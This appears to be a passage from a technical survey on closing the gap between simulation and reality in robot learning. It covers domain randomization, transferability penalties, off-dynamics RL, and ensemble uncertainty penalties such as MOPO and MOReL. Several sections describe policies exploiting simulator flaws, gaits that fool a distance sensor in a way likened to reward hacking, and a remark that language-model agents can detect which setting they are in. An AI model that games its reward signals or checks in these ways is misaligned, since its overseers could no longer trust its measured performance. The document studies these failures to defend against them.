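Other theoretical results also need restrictive assumptions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists work that proves bounds on the gap between simulation and reality under domain randomization. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that all the bounds known to its authors assume a finite set of actions, but robot controllers often choose from a continuous range.

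### When the ranges are too wide or miss something

Wider ranges cover larger modeling errors, but they also make the task harder. A robot that must walk the same way on ice and on rubber will take short, careful steps on both. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2023) describes this as trading optimality for robustness. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balances a pendulum, and even small variations of up to 10% lowered the average reward during training from 428 to 398. On 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, however, the randomized policy scored 643, while the policy trained without randomization scored 440.

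*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomization ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in following a commanded forward speed was highest with narrow ranges (0.35 m/s), lower with wide ones (0.27 m/s) and lowest with ranges tuned between them (0.20 m/s). The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed.

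Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed randomization ranges and found that policies took longer to learn when the ranges were wider. They suspect that with wide enough ranges and a hard enough task, a new policy would never succeed often enough to learn anything. Automatic randomization avoids this by starting with an easy version of the task. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter.

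Well-chosen ranges help with effects outside the chosen parameters only if varying those parameters happens to imitate the missing effect. Varying joint damping might prepare a policy for some kinds of drag that the simulator leaves out. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of chips under the real puck, which changed how it slid, and the policy still succeeded 91% of the time. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand and tied some of its fingers together. The policy could still make several moves, but they did not measure how much worse it got.

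They also tried to account directly for what the simulator leaves out, by using randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulation in ways that no physical parameter describes. These disturbances help against a trick that works in every version of the simulation, such as a robot exploding, only if they happen to stop the trick from working.

### When a policy can tell which version it is in

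A policy with memory can observe how the world responds and adjust its behavior to each version. This would explain why the policy with memory did best in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that when there are too many versions for a network to memorize a solution to each, it learns a general way of adapting instead.

They looked for this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flips slowed and then sped up again. Changing the physics mid-trial had a similar effect and also caused more failures, probably because the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics.

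Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the cube's size and mass from the policy's memory. After a few seconds of handling, the network was right more than 80% of the time about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy for mass was only 50 to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The policy's memory seems to store mainly information needed for the task.

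This ability helps when the versions differ in the same ways real robots might. A policy that can detect low friction can be careful on slippery surfaces without being careful everywhere, and can adjust to a real value the engineer never measured.

But it can also preserve the tricks that randomization was supposed to remove. In the grip example, a policy that can detect friction in advance uses the wedge in the 40% of versions where it works and the ordinary grip elsewhere. It averages 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 points, more than the 70 for always using the ordinary grip, so training now rewards the policy for learning the wedge.

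On the real hand this does no harm as long as the policy correctly detects low friction. But suppose it estimates friction from how slowly the cube slides when the fingers loosen. If slack in the real hand's tendons also slows the slide, the policy will treat the real fingertips as sticky, use the wedge and drop the cube. A policy without memory would have gained nothing by keeping the wedge. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Akkaya and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake. The nearest evidence is the failures after a sudden change in physics, which suggest that acting on a wrong estimate of the world can hurt performance.

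Whether randomization works therefore depends on what the policy can detect before it commits to a trick. If the only way to test for sticky fingertips is to try the wedge, and a failed wedge drops the cube, the average goes back to 44 and the trick isn't worthwhile. The trick is still worthwhile if the policy can detect the friction with a harmless movement. The policy doesn't even need memory if a single observation reveals the version, for example because the simulator always draws sticky fingertips in a different color. The same concern applies to language-model agents, whose prompts can contain many such clues.

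### Current practice

Domain randomization is now standard for walking humanoids, according to *FADA* (2026). It is rarely used alone. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first reducing the gap as far as possible, then using training methods such as randomization for what remains. Engineers often start with *system identification*, measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), for example, researchers drove each joint of a robot arm and hand back and forth, recorded the motion, and fitted the simulated joint's stiffness and damping to it. They then randomized the physics and sensor readings, with larger ranges for the objects the hand would hold.

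There is still no general list of what to vary. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid that walks using camera images succeeded in 41% of simulated tests with altered lighting and camera positions. Randomizing the camera during training raised this to 48%, randomizing the lighting raised it to 87%, and doing both raised it to 90%. By contrast, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that for robot arms, the camera's position and the height of the table mattered most and appearance mattered less, both in simulation and in reality. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied far fewer parameters than an earlier project, over wider ranges, because this made tuning easier. It found no clear benefit from randomizing how strongly the motors respond.

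The ranges can also come from real measurements, as in the method of Tiboni and colleagues. They record the robot while a person guides it or a safe existing policy controls it. The algorithm then puts the simulator into each recorded state, repeats the recorded actions under many different settings, and compares the resulting states with the real ones. It adjusts the center and spread of each parameter's distribution to make the real outcomes as likely as possible. It also allows for measurement noise, so that it doesn't widen the ranges to account for every mismatch. If the allowance is too small, the ranges become too wide, and if it is too large, they shrink toward single values.

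The algorithm can learn only from what happened in these recordings. It can't estimate an object's friction if the object never moves, and a recording made before training may not include the situations that the finished policy steers the robot into. Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe therefore ends with running the trained policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator based on the results, and training again.

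## Penalizing predicted mismatch between simulation and reality

A trial on a real robot can show that a simulator is wrong without showing how to fix it. The *transferability approach*, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed in the early 2010s, uses such trials to predict which other behaviors are simulated inaccurately, and penalizes those behaviors instead of fixing the simulator. Mouret and colleagues point out that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools go wrong and avoid relying on those parts. The method gives a training algorithm similar information, which it would otherwise lack.

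### How the method works

The method starts with a *disparity measure*, a number for how differently the same controller behaves in simulation and on the robot. For a walking robot, this could be the difference in distance covered, or the squared gap between the simulated and real paths of the robot's body, summed over the run. The second measure is stricter because it also penalizes a gait that covers the right distance in the wrong direction.

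Each measurement requires a real trial, so the algorithm can measure only a few controllers. It estimates the disparity of the rest with a *surrogate model*, a formula that is quick to compute and is fitted to the trials so far. The inputs are usually features of the simulated behavior, such as the average height of the robot's body, rather than the controller's internal parameters. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A surrogate that receives the body's height can learn from a few trials that controllers that send the body above a certain height will not transfer. Learning this from the motor settings would be much harder.

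The surrogate can be very simple. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used inverse distance weighting on a four-legged robot. It averages the disparities of the tested gaits, giving more weight to gaits that resemble the new one. If the weights are one over the squared distance between behaviors, then

predicted disparity = Σ (dᵢ / rᵢ²) ÷ Σ (1 / rᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the measured disparity of tested gait i and rᵢ is its distance from the new gait. Suppose the robot has tried two gaits, with disparities of 90 and 10. A new gait at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second gets a prediction of (90 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 82.

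Such an average always lies between the smallest and largest disparities measured so far. If every tested gait has transferred well, the formula predicts that a gait using a completely new trick will transfer well too. The choice of what to test next therefore matters. In the four-legged robot study, the algorithm tested one gait every 20 generations, picking the one that differed most from the rest of the population. Later versions picked at random. Testing during the search, rather than only before it, also concentrates the trials on the kinds of behavior the search currently favors.

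### How strong the penalty should be

The simplest way to use the prediction is to subtract it from the simulated score, multiplied by a weight w:

penalized score = simulated score − w × disparity

Take three gaits, and assume for now that the predicted disparities are exactly right.

| Gait | Simulated score | Real score | Disparity | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 40 | 90 | 130 − 90w |
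| B | 90 | 85 | 5 | 90 − 5w |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Without a penalty, A scores highest, and the robot gets the worst of the three gaits. B scores higher than A when 90 − 5w exceeds 130 − 90w, which requires w above 40/85, or about 0.47. B stays ahead of C until 90 − 5w falls to 60, at w = 6. Any weight between about 0.47 and 6 therefore selects the best real gait. A larger weight selects C, which is slow but which the simulator predicts perfectly.

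At w = 1, the penalized scores in this example equal the real scores, but only when the surrogate predicts the disparities correctly. If it predicts a disparity of 30 for gait A instead of 90, A still ranks first until w reaches 1.6. A larger w gives some protection against underestimates like this, but makes the search more likely to settle for something like C. If the disparity measure compares paths rather than scores, its units differ from the score's, so a weight of 1 has no special meaning.

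Koos, Mouret and Doncieux avoid setting a weight during the search by treating simulated score and predicted transferability as separate objectives. Their algorithm keeps every gait that no other gait beats on both. A, B and C would all survive, because none of them beats another on both objectives. A gait with a simulated score of 80 and a disparity of 20 would be discarded, because B has a higher score and a lower disparity. At the end, the algorithm picks the gait with the highest simulated score among those that meet a threshold for transferability. If the maximum disparity were 10, it would pick B, and if the maximum were 3, it would pick C. Someone still has to choose how much mismatch to tolerate, but can do so after seeing the trade-offs.

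### Mapping the gap for one robot

The main test used a four-legged robot with eight motors, built from a hobby kit. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determined its gait, and the score was the distance it covered in 10 seconds. Mouret and colleagues first optimized the gait in simulation alone. Over ten runs, the best simulated gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm on the real robot, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

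Because there were only two parameters, the researchers could map nearly everything the robot could do. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the real robot, which took more than 15 hours of walking, and interpolated between the real results. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real one is noisier but has only one important peak, which overlaps with part of one of the simulated peaks. Another simulated peak, in a corner of the map, consists of gaits that score very well in simulation and very badly in reality. The simulated map alone gives an optimizer no basis for choosing between these two simulated peaks.

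Much of the mismatch comes from slipping feet, which the simulator models poorly, and from gaits that often leave the robot off balance, so that small errors grow quickly. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both maps, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand. So the simulator was accurate enough for some good gaits, even though the gaits that performed best in simulation were misleading.

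The researchers then ran the full method with about ten real trials per run and compared it with several alternatives:

- Optimizing directly on the robot, with 20 real trials.
- Optimizing in simulation, then improving the result with ten steps of local search on the robot.
- Fitting a surrogate to the real distances themselves and searching for the gait with the best predicted distance.

The transferability approach produced the gaits that walked farthest on the real robot. Local search improved the gaits found in simulation, but they remained much worse than those from the transferability approach. Local search could make only small adjustments, which don't help much when a gait starts near a poor local optimum. Using a surrogate model to predict the distance walked on the real robot worked better than optimizing in simulation alone, but not significantly better than optimizing directly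 on the robot.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2016) reports distances of 1,190 mm in simulation and 1,090 mm in reality for the transferability approach, after 11 real trials. Its gaits covered less distance in simulation than those from ordinary optimization, but went more than two and a half times as far on the robot.

The best possible gait covers about 1,500 mm in reality, so the method lost more than a quarter of the achievable distance. The problem was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux obtained similar results in a second experiment, in which a small wheeled robot had to navigate a T-shaped maze like Jakobi's. The search in that experiment had to set the weights of a neural network, so the success did not depend on having only two parameters.

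### Why limits can be easier to learn than corrections

Mouret and colleagues argue that real trials are better used to learn where a simulator fails than to improve it, because improving it is usually a much harder learning problem. To predict how far an arbitrary gait will really carry the robot, a model has to capture the physics of moving bodies, which can't be learned from ten or twenty short runs. Recognizing gaits that will not transfer may take only a simple rule, such as "the legs move too fast". The simulator already contains centuries of knowledge about mechanics, so the surrogate only has to identify where the simulator is unreliable.

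Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also say that some effects, such as lift, are hard to add to a simulator. A surrogate can still learn, without representing air, that fast, flapping movements transfer badly.

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) tested this argument on a damaged robot in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*. They gave a six-legged robot a simulation of its undamaged body, then removed or shortened legs or cut the power to one. Gaits that depend on a missing leg work in the simulation but not on the robot, so the damage creates a large reality gap. Without identifying the damage, the algorithm learns which patterns of foot contact lead to a mismatch and searches for fast gaits that avoid them.

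Each run used 25 three-second tests and took about 20 minutes, most of it computing time. The robot's standard gait covered 78 cm in three seconds before the damage and 0 to 26 cm after it. The new gaits typically covered 30 to 65 cm. Koos and colleagues also tried a rival algorithm, which used its tests to correct the simulation and then optimized inside the corrected version. They tried it on three kinds of damage, and it found no working gait for any of them. Sometimes it inferred the wrong body shape, and nothing prevented it from exploiting the errors that remained in the corrected simulation.

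This comparison favors learning the simulation's limits over correcting it when tests are scarce. The result might differ with hundreds of tests. The two methods can also work together. Koos and colleagues suggest correcting the simulation when the damage is severe, then applying the transferability penalty to the corrected version.

### A sensor that the gaits could fool

The six-legged robot also had a problem that resembles reward hacking. It measured its progress with a camera, a depth sensor, and software that turned the images into distances. Local search, which maximized the measured distance, found several gaits that made the software greatly overestimate how far the robot had moved.

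The transferability approach mostly avoided such gaits. It maximized the distance in simulation and used the sensor only to check for a mismatch. When a gait caused a false sensor reading, the measured distance differed sharply from the simulated one, so the algorithm treated the gait as untrustworthy. Koos and colleagues call this a "credibility check" on the sensor.

Both the simulation and the sensor made errors in this experiment, but the check worked because those errors were different. A gait that caused errors in the camera software usually had no special effect on the simulated physics. If a behavior raised the simulated and measured distances by the same amount, the disparity would be zero and the penalty would not affect it. The method therefore needs a second source of evidence whose errors are at least partly independent of the simulation's.

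### What the method assumes

The simulator has to be accurate for at least one behavior that is good enough to use. This assumption held less well when the six-legged robot was missing a hind leg. Nearly all fast simulated gaits became unstable, and the robot tipped over in about half of the 25 tests. The implementation discarded those tests, so the surrogate had little data to learn from, and the resulting gaits were not significantly better than those from local search. When the robot was missing a middle leg, which matters less for balance, the gaits were about three times as fast as those from local search.

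With only a few real tests, the method also has to learn where the simulator is accurate. Cully and Mouret tried a harder version of this problem, searching for hundreds of gaits at once so that the six-legged robot could walk and turn in many directions. Each run used 60 real tests and produced about 375 gaits. They then divided the robot's surroundings into 30 areas and ran the gait with the best predicted transferability in each area on the robot. The median distance between the simulated and real endpoints was 13.5 cm, for walks of roughly 20 to 60 cm. But in every run, a few gaits missed by much more, because they came from regions where the surrogate was wrong.

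The search favors behaviors with low predicted disparity, so it also selects behaviors whose disparity the surrogate underestimates, much as ordinary training selects behaviors that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Further real tests can correct the surrogate's mistakes, but only if they include those behaviors.

The penalty can also fall on harmless mismatches. If a gait works better in reality than in simulation, most disparity measures count the difference against it. A gait that walks equally well in reality but follows a different path is also penalized. Jakobi required only that a controller do its job on the real robot, whereas the transferability approach also penalizes a controller when the simulation mispredicts how it will do that job. This can rule out excellent gaits, which is one reason to expect good solutions rather than the best ones.

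In return, designers do not need to work out in advance what to randomize and how, which Mouret and colleagues describe as hard for legged robots.

### A penalty at every step

The methods so far give each behavior one penalty for a whole run. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for modern reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward at every step. For a step from one state to the next after some action, the adjustment is

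Δr = log p(next state in reality) − log p(next state in simulation)

where both probabilities depend on the current state and the action. If an outcome is equally likely in both settings, Δr is zero. If it happens 90% of the time in simulation but only 9% of the time in reality, Δr is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A policy therefore loses reward for using steps that work mainly in the simulator.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method estimates the adjustment with two classifiers, neural networks that predict whether a step came from the simulator or from reality. The first classifier receives the state, the action and the next state, while the second receives only the state and the action. Subtracting the second estimate from the first leaves the evidence provided by the next state. Without this subtraction, the method could penalize a state merely because the policy had visited it more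 often in simulation. In the experiments, removing the second classifier made the results considerably worse.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method under two conditions. Any step that is possible in reality must be possible in the simulator, and the best real policy must score about as well in the simulator as in reality. The policy that maximizes the adjusted reward then falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the difference allowed in the second condition. (The scores in the theorem include a bonus for varied actions.) The second condition is a stricter form of the assumption behind the transferability approach, since the simulator must be accurate for the best behavior, not just for a good one. The theorem also applies only when Δr is exact, so it does not cover errors in the classifiers.

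The experiments used simulated robots for both the training simulator and the "real" setting. In three tasks, the "real" robot had a disabled joint that worked normally in the simulator, and in a fourth it faced an obstacle that the simulator lacked. On three of the four tasks, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning directly in the "real" setting, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience from that setting. Simply training in the simulator and then continuing in the "real" setting did about as well as the method on two of the tasks.

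In one run, they turned on the penalty only after 100,000 steps of ordinary training. Until then, Δr fell steadily as the policy learned to use the joint that was broken in the "real" robot. Δr rose once the penalty applied and reached zero after about a million steps. By then, the policy used only movements that looked the same in both settings.

The method assumes that the reward function is the same in simulation and reality and only the environment's response to actions differs. It can discourage a policy from relying on false physics, but it does not check the reward function for errors.

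### Fast partial checks and slow accurate ones

Mouret and colleagues describe their method as combining a fast but only partly accurate evaluation with a slow but accurate one, a description that doesn't require a robot or a physics simulator. The fast evaluation scores every candidate, while the slow one scores a few and a surrogate extends its results to the rest.

Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011), in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, applied the idea to controllers that work in one situation and fail in others. Their method, ProGAb, scores every controller on a single version of a task, which is the fast evaluation. The slow evaluation uses a large *validation set* of versions with different room sizes and starting positions, and ProGAb runs only one controller per generation on the whole set. It keeps a separate *test set* for a final check.

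The one difference between ProGAb and the original approach is that ProGAb's surrogate predicts the slow score rather than the mismatch between the two scores. The search then optimizes jointly for a high fast score, a high predicted slow score, and unusual behavior.

In the first task, a simulated robot received two signals in a row and had to turn left in a T-shaped maze for one combination of signals and right for all others. The validation set had 180 versions of the task. All the methods had the same total budget of 3.8 million evaluations, and Pinville and colleagues ran each method 20 times.

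| Method | Versions solved in the validation set (median) |
|---|---|
| One fixed version | 3 of 180 |
| Ten fixed versions | 80 of 180 |
| Ten versions, redrawn every generation | 153 of 180 |
| ProGAb | 170 of 180 |

The controllers trained on one version solved that version perfectly and failed on almost all the others. Redrawing the versions, a simple form of Jakobi's method, came close to ProGAb but needed about two to three times as many evaluations. On the test set, ProGAb's controllers still solved a median of 150 out of 180 versions.

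The second task, in which a robot had to find up to four balls and carry each one to a basket, was harder and separated the two methods more clearly. With redrawn versions, the best controllers collected a median of 2.13 balls on the validation set but only 0.74 on the test set. ProGAb's controllers collected 2.63 and 2.23. Part of the difference may come from the narrow validation set, which had only one starting angle and two starting positions, while the test set had four angles and ten positions. Jakobi's full method would have varied the starting angle and position more widely. All of these trials took place in simulation, so they show that a few slow checks can improve generalization to new versions of a task, but not that the controllers would work on a real robot.

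### From learned limits to simulators that report their confidence

*Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) used the approach to tune the gait of a less stable machine, a small humanoid that can fall if its steps are slightly irregular. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe a later variant that generates thousands of different gaits in simulation beforehand. A damaged robot then tries about a dozen of them, using each result to choose the next, until it finds one that works.

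Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that simulators will ever be both fast enough for this kind of search and accurate enough to make the reality gap unimportant. They propose that a simulator should return a predicted score for each behavior and an estimate of how reliable that prediction is. The estimate could come from a shared database of real trials, so that each laboratory doesn't have to rediscover the simulator's limits. It could also come from simulating the same behavior many times with slightly different settings, such as friction, and treating a large spread in the scores as a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

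The second option needs no real trials, but like domain randomization it misses errors that all the variants share. If a simulated robot can gain speed by exploding at every level of friction, the simulator will assign high confidence to a behavior that no real robot could perform.

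## Penalizing uncertainty in learned simulators

When a simulator is a neural network, it can provide the kind of reliability estimate that Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis proposed. Researchers usually get this estimate by training several networks on the same recordings and measuring how much their predictions differ. Much of this work comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where the training algorithm receives a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real setting. This suits fields such as driving and healthcare, where trial and error is dangerous. But it also means that no real trial can expose a simulator's mistakes during training.

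### How disagreement measures uncertainty

A learned simulator predicts the next state from the current state and action. An *ensemble* is a group of such networks that start from different random weights and process the same recordings in a different order. Training pulls the networks toward the same prediction where there are many similar recordings, but they usually disagree where there are few, because each prediction then depends on how that network extrapolates. Disagreement can also be used to measure uncertainty in other learned predictors, including reward models.

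Disagreement reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, while *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world. In Doom, for example, a monster may fire or wait. More recordings would give a better estimate of how often it fires, but they would not show what it will do next. A policy can plan for this randomness if the simulator has the right odds, but those odds may be wrong when data are lacking.

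Many learned simulators output both a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next state. The ensemble's total variance for one such number then has two parts:

total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their means

Suppose two networks each predict that a robot's foot will land 10 cm ahead, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The total variance is 9 cm², all of it from the randomness each network predicts. If their means were 4 and 16 cm instead, the total would be 9 + 36 = 45 cm², most of it from disagreement between the networks.

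### MOPO: subtracting the estimated error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies in a learned simulator with a modified reward:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is the estimated error of the simulator's prediction for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy can still visit badly modeled states, but only if the reward there outweighs the penalty.

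The justification starts from an exact formula for the gap between a policy's simulated and real returns:

simulated return − real return = γ × E[ G(s, a) ]

γ is the discount on later rewards, and E adds up G over the policy's simulated run with the same discount. G(s, a) is the difference between the return the policy could earn in reality from the simulator's next state and the return it could earn from the real next state. If the simulator moves a robot's foot to the wrong place but the robot can walk equally well from there, G is zero.

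Nobody can compute G without knowing the real system, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. If no reward is larger than R in size, no state can be worth more than R/(1 − γ). The size of G is then at most R/(1 − γ) times the distance between the simulated and real probabilities of each next state. Now assume that u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. With λ = γR/(1 − γ), it follows that for every policy

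real return ≥ penalized simulated return

Maximizing the penalized return therefore raises a lower bound on real performance. The result also shows how much the penalty can cost. Let ε(π) be the total discounted value of u along a simulated run of some policy π:

1. The trained policy's real return is at least its own penalized return.
2. That penalized return is at least π's penalized return, because training picked the policy with the highest one.
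3. π's penalized return is its simulated return minus λε(π), and its simulated return is at least its real return minus λε(π).

The trained policy's real return is therefore at least π's real return minus 2λε(π). If π is the policy that produced the recordings, the simulator should be accurate along its path, so ε(π) should be small and the trained policy should not do much worse than π. If π is the best possible policy, 2λε(π) is small only when π stays where the simulator is accurate.

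All of this depends on u never falling below the true error. Yu and colleagues assume this in their theory, but in practice they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble outputs, which they say has no theoretical guarantee. That standard deviation is also one network's own estimate of randomness, so it doesn't measure disagreement between networks. The theoretical λ is of little practical use, since it would be 99 with rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99. Yu and colleagues leave λ for the user to set, which is hard to do well without real trials.

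### MOReL: ending the run where networks disagree

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed a stricter method at the same time. It measures disagreement by the largest difference between any two networks' predictions:

disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a) ‖

where fᵢ(s, a) is network i's predicted next state. If the disagreement is at or below a threshold, the simulated run continues normally. If it is above the threshold, the run moves to a special state called HALT, which it can never leave, and the policy receives a reward of −κ at every step from then on. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar territory, whereas in MOReL one such step ends the run.

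Kidambi and colleagues also prove that the modified simulator cannot overrate a policy by much. Suppose that wherever the run continues, the simulator's error is at most α, measured as the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome. Then, apart from a term for errors in the starting states,

return in the modified simulator ≤ real return + α × 2γR/(1 − γ)²

This bound can be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. With a 1% error at each step, the bound allows the simulator to overrate a policy by 198 points, almost the entire range. As with MOPO, the practical version has no guarantee, because low disagreement does not prove low error.

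### Benchmark results and later methods

Both teams tested their methods on recordings of three simulated robots, part of the D4RL benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the three robots. The first column shows the method that MOPO extends, which uses a learned simulator without the penalty. CQL uses no simulator and assigns low value to actions missing from the recordings.

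| Source of the recordings | No penalty | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 15 | 20 | 39 | 18 |
| Partly trained policy | 15 | 29 | 72 | 69 |
| All experience from partial training | 40 | 53 | 61 | 42 |
| Half from an expert, half from a weaker policy | 24 | 44 | 86 | 91 |
| Average | 24 | 37 | 64 | 55 |

MOPO's penalty helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and recordings. The exception was a hopping robot with partly expert recordings, where MOPO scored 24, compared with 56 without the penalty. Simply imitating the recordings scored 112. The difference between MOPO's and MOReL's results does not show which penalty is better, because the two methods also train the policy with different algorithms.

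MOPO did well on tasks that required behavior absent from the recordings. Given recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, it trained a policy to jump as well. That policy earned 4,017 points, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the same method without the penalty. In MOReL's training curves, performance without the HALT state often rose at first and then collapsed after a few hundred updates, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the simulator. With the HALT state, performance rose steadily and the simulated return never substantially exceeded the real one.

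*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, but later algorithms apply the penalty elsewhere. Most train a second network to estimate *value*, the total reward a policy can expect from a given state and action. COMBO, which *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as an extension of MOPO with stronger guarantees, lowers these value estimates instead of deducting uncertainty from the reward. Some robot systems still deduct a penalty based on disagreement, including the one for a four-legged robot discussed below.

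### When the estimates track the wrong errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well different penalties track a simulator's true errors. In the easier test, they trained ensembles on recordings of one policy and measured the ensembles' errors on recordings of other policies. The harder test used policies that exploit the simulator. They trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose simulated returns most exceeded their real returns, and replayed each simulated step in the real environment, which for this benchmark is the original physics program.

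The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 means a penalty put all the errors in the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| Penalty | Cheetah, other recordings | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
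| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first three penalties are useful in all four tests, but on the cheetah they are much less accurate for policies that exploit the simulator, where accuracy matters most. Their accuracy does not drop this way on the hopper. Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties can assign high certainty to situations far from the recordings, which is reasonable if the simulator extrapolates correctly but dangerous otherwise.

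MOPO's lower bound requires u to be at least as large as the error, so ranking the errors correctly is not enough. If the errors in three situations are 10, 20 and 30, estimates of 1, 2 and 3 rank them perfectly but are all ten times too small. A larger λ can fix this if u is too small by the same factor everywhere.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether these penalties work for the reason their developers gave. They replaced the learned simulator with the exact program behind the benchmark and kept everything else the same. With no error to penalize, the uncertainty penalties dropped to zero. The methods then failed completely on most tasks, although performance should have improved if simulator errors had been the main problem.

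The failure comes from how these methods learn values. To keep errors from accumulating, they simulate only a few steps at a time, each time starting from a recorded state. After each step, the algorithm updates the value network:

value of (s, a) ← reward + γ × value of the next state

The update treats the next state's value as correct. Normally the algorithm corrects that value later, when a run continues from that state. But some states are so far from the recordings that a run can only reach them on its last step. The algorithm uses the values of these *edge-of-reach* states but never corrects them. If the value network gives one a value of 50 when its real value is 5, the policy learns to head for it, and the error spreads to the values of the states that lead there.

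In the experiments, value estimates grew without limit. Exploitation of simulator errors could have caused this only if the policy had collected simulated rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had helped mostly by accident, because they discouraged policies from going near the edge. Their method, RAVL, lowers the value estimates directly and works even when the simulator is perfect.

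This weakens MOPO's benchmark results as evidence that uncertainty penalties prevent simulator exploitation, because part of the improvement probably came from fixing a different problem. The issue may matter less for MOReL, which *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes as designed to work without such short runs.

### An audit of a simulator for a walking robot

The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A later version subtracts the disagreement between five predictors from the reward, and its developers reported that the resulting policies worked on the real robot. In the most detailed recent test, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) rebuilt the simulator from the published code and tested policies in a separate physics model of the robot. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes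 there, which suggests that the test was fair.

The published recordings cover 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot trots on flat ground and never falls. Singh trained three single-network simulators on these recordings, without an uncertainty penalty. They were accurate on recordings held out from training, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator, which does have the penalty, fell in 10% of episodes. The three failed policies had earned higher simulated returns (3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07), though the missing penalty may account for some of the difference.

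Singh then looked for the cause. Policies that always fell in the physics model fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes in the rebuilt simulators. When Singh gave these simulators the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. The held-out recordings could not reveal the problem because, like the training data, they showed only a robot trotting well.

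Singh rebuilt the simulator from the same recordings, with five predictors and the uncertainty penalty, and trained two policies in it. One never fell because it stood still, and the other fell in every episode. This simulator predicted a fall in every simulated episode by about step 17, which is the opposite of the single-network simulators' flaw. Two policies are too few to say how often the penalty fails, but they show that adding it did not make up for the missing data.

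More data did not solve the problem either. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, including failed policies and random movements, and trained new five-predictor simulators. In one of them, simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during policy training. The policy had learned to end each episode immediately, because the penalty for disagreement was larger than any reward for walking. If the reward for walking is 0.5 per step and the penalty is 0.8, every step lowers the total reward by 0.3, and a policy can do better by falling over at once. MOReL avoids this by applying the penalty for every step after the run halts. Singh also found two design mistakes in these simulators, including too little training, so the result does not show that 6 million steps are insufficient.

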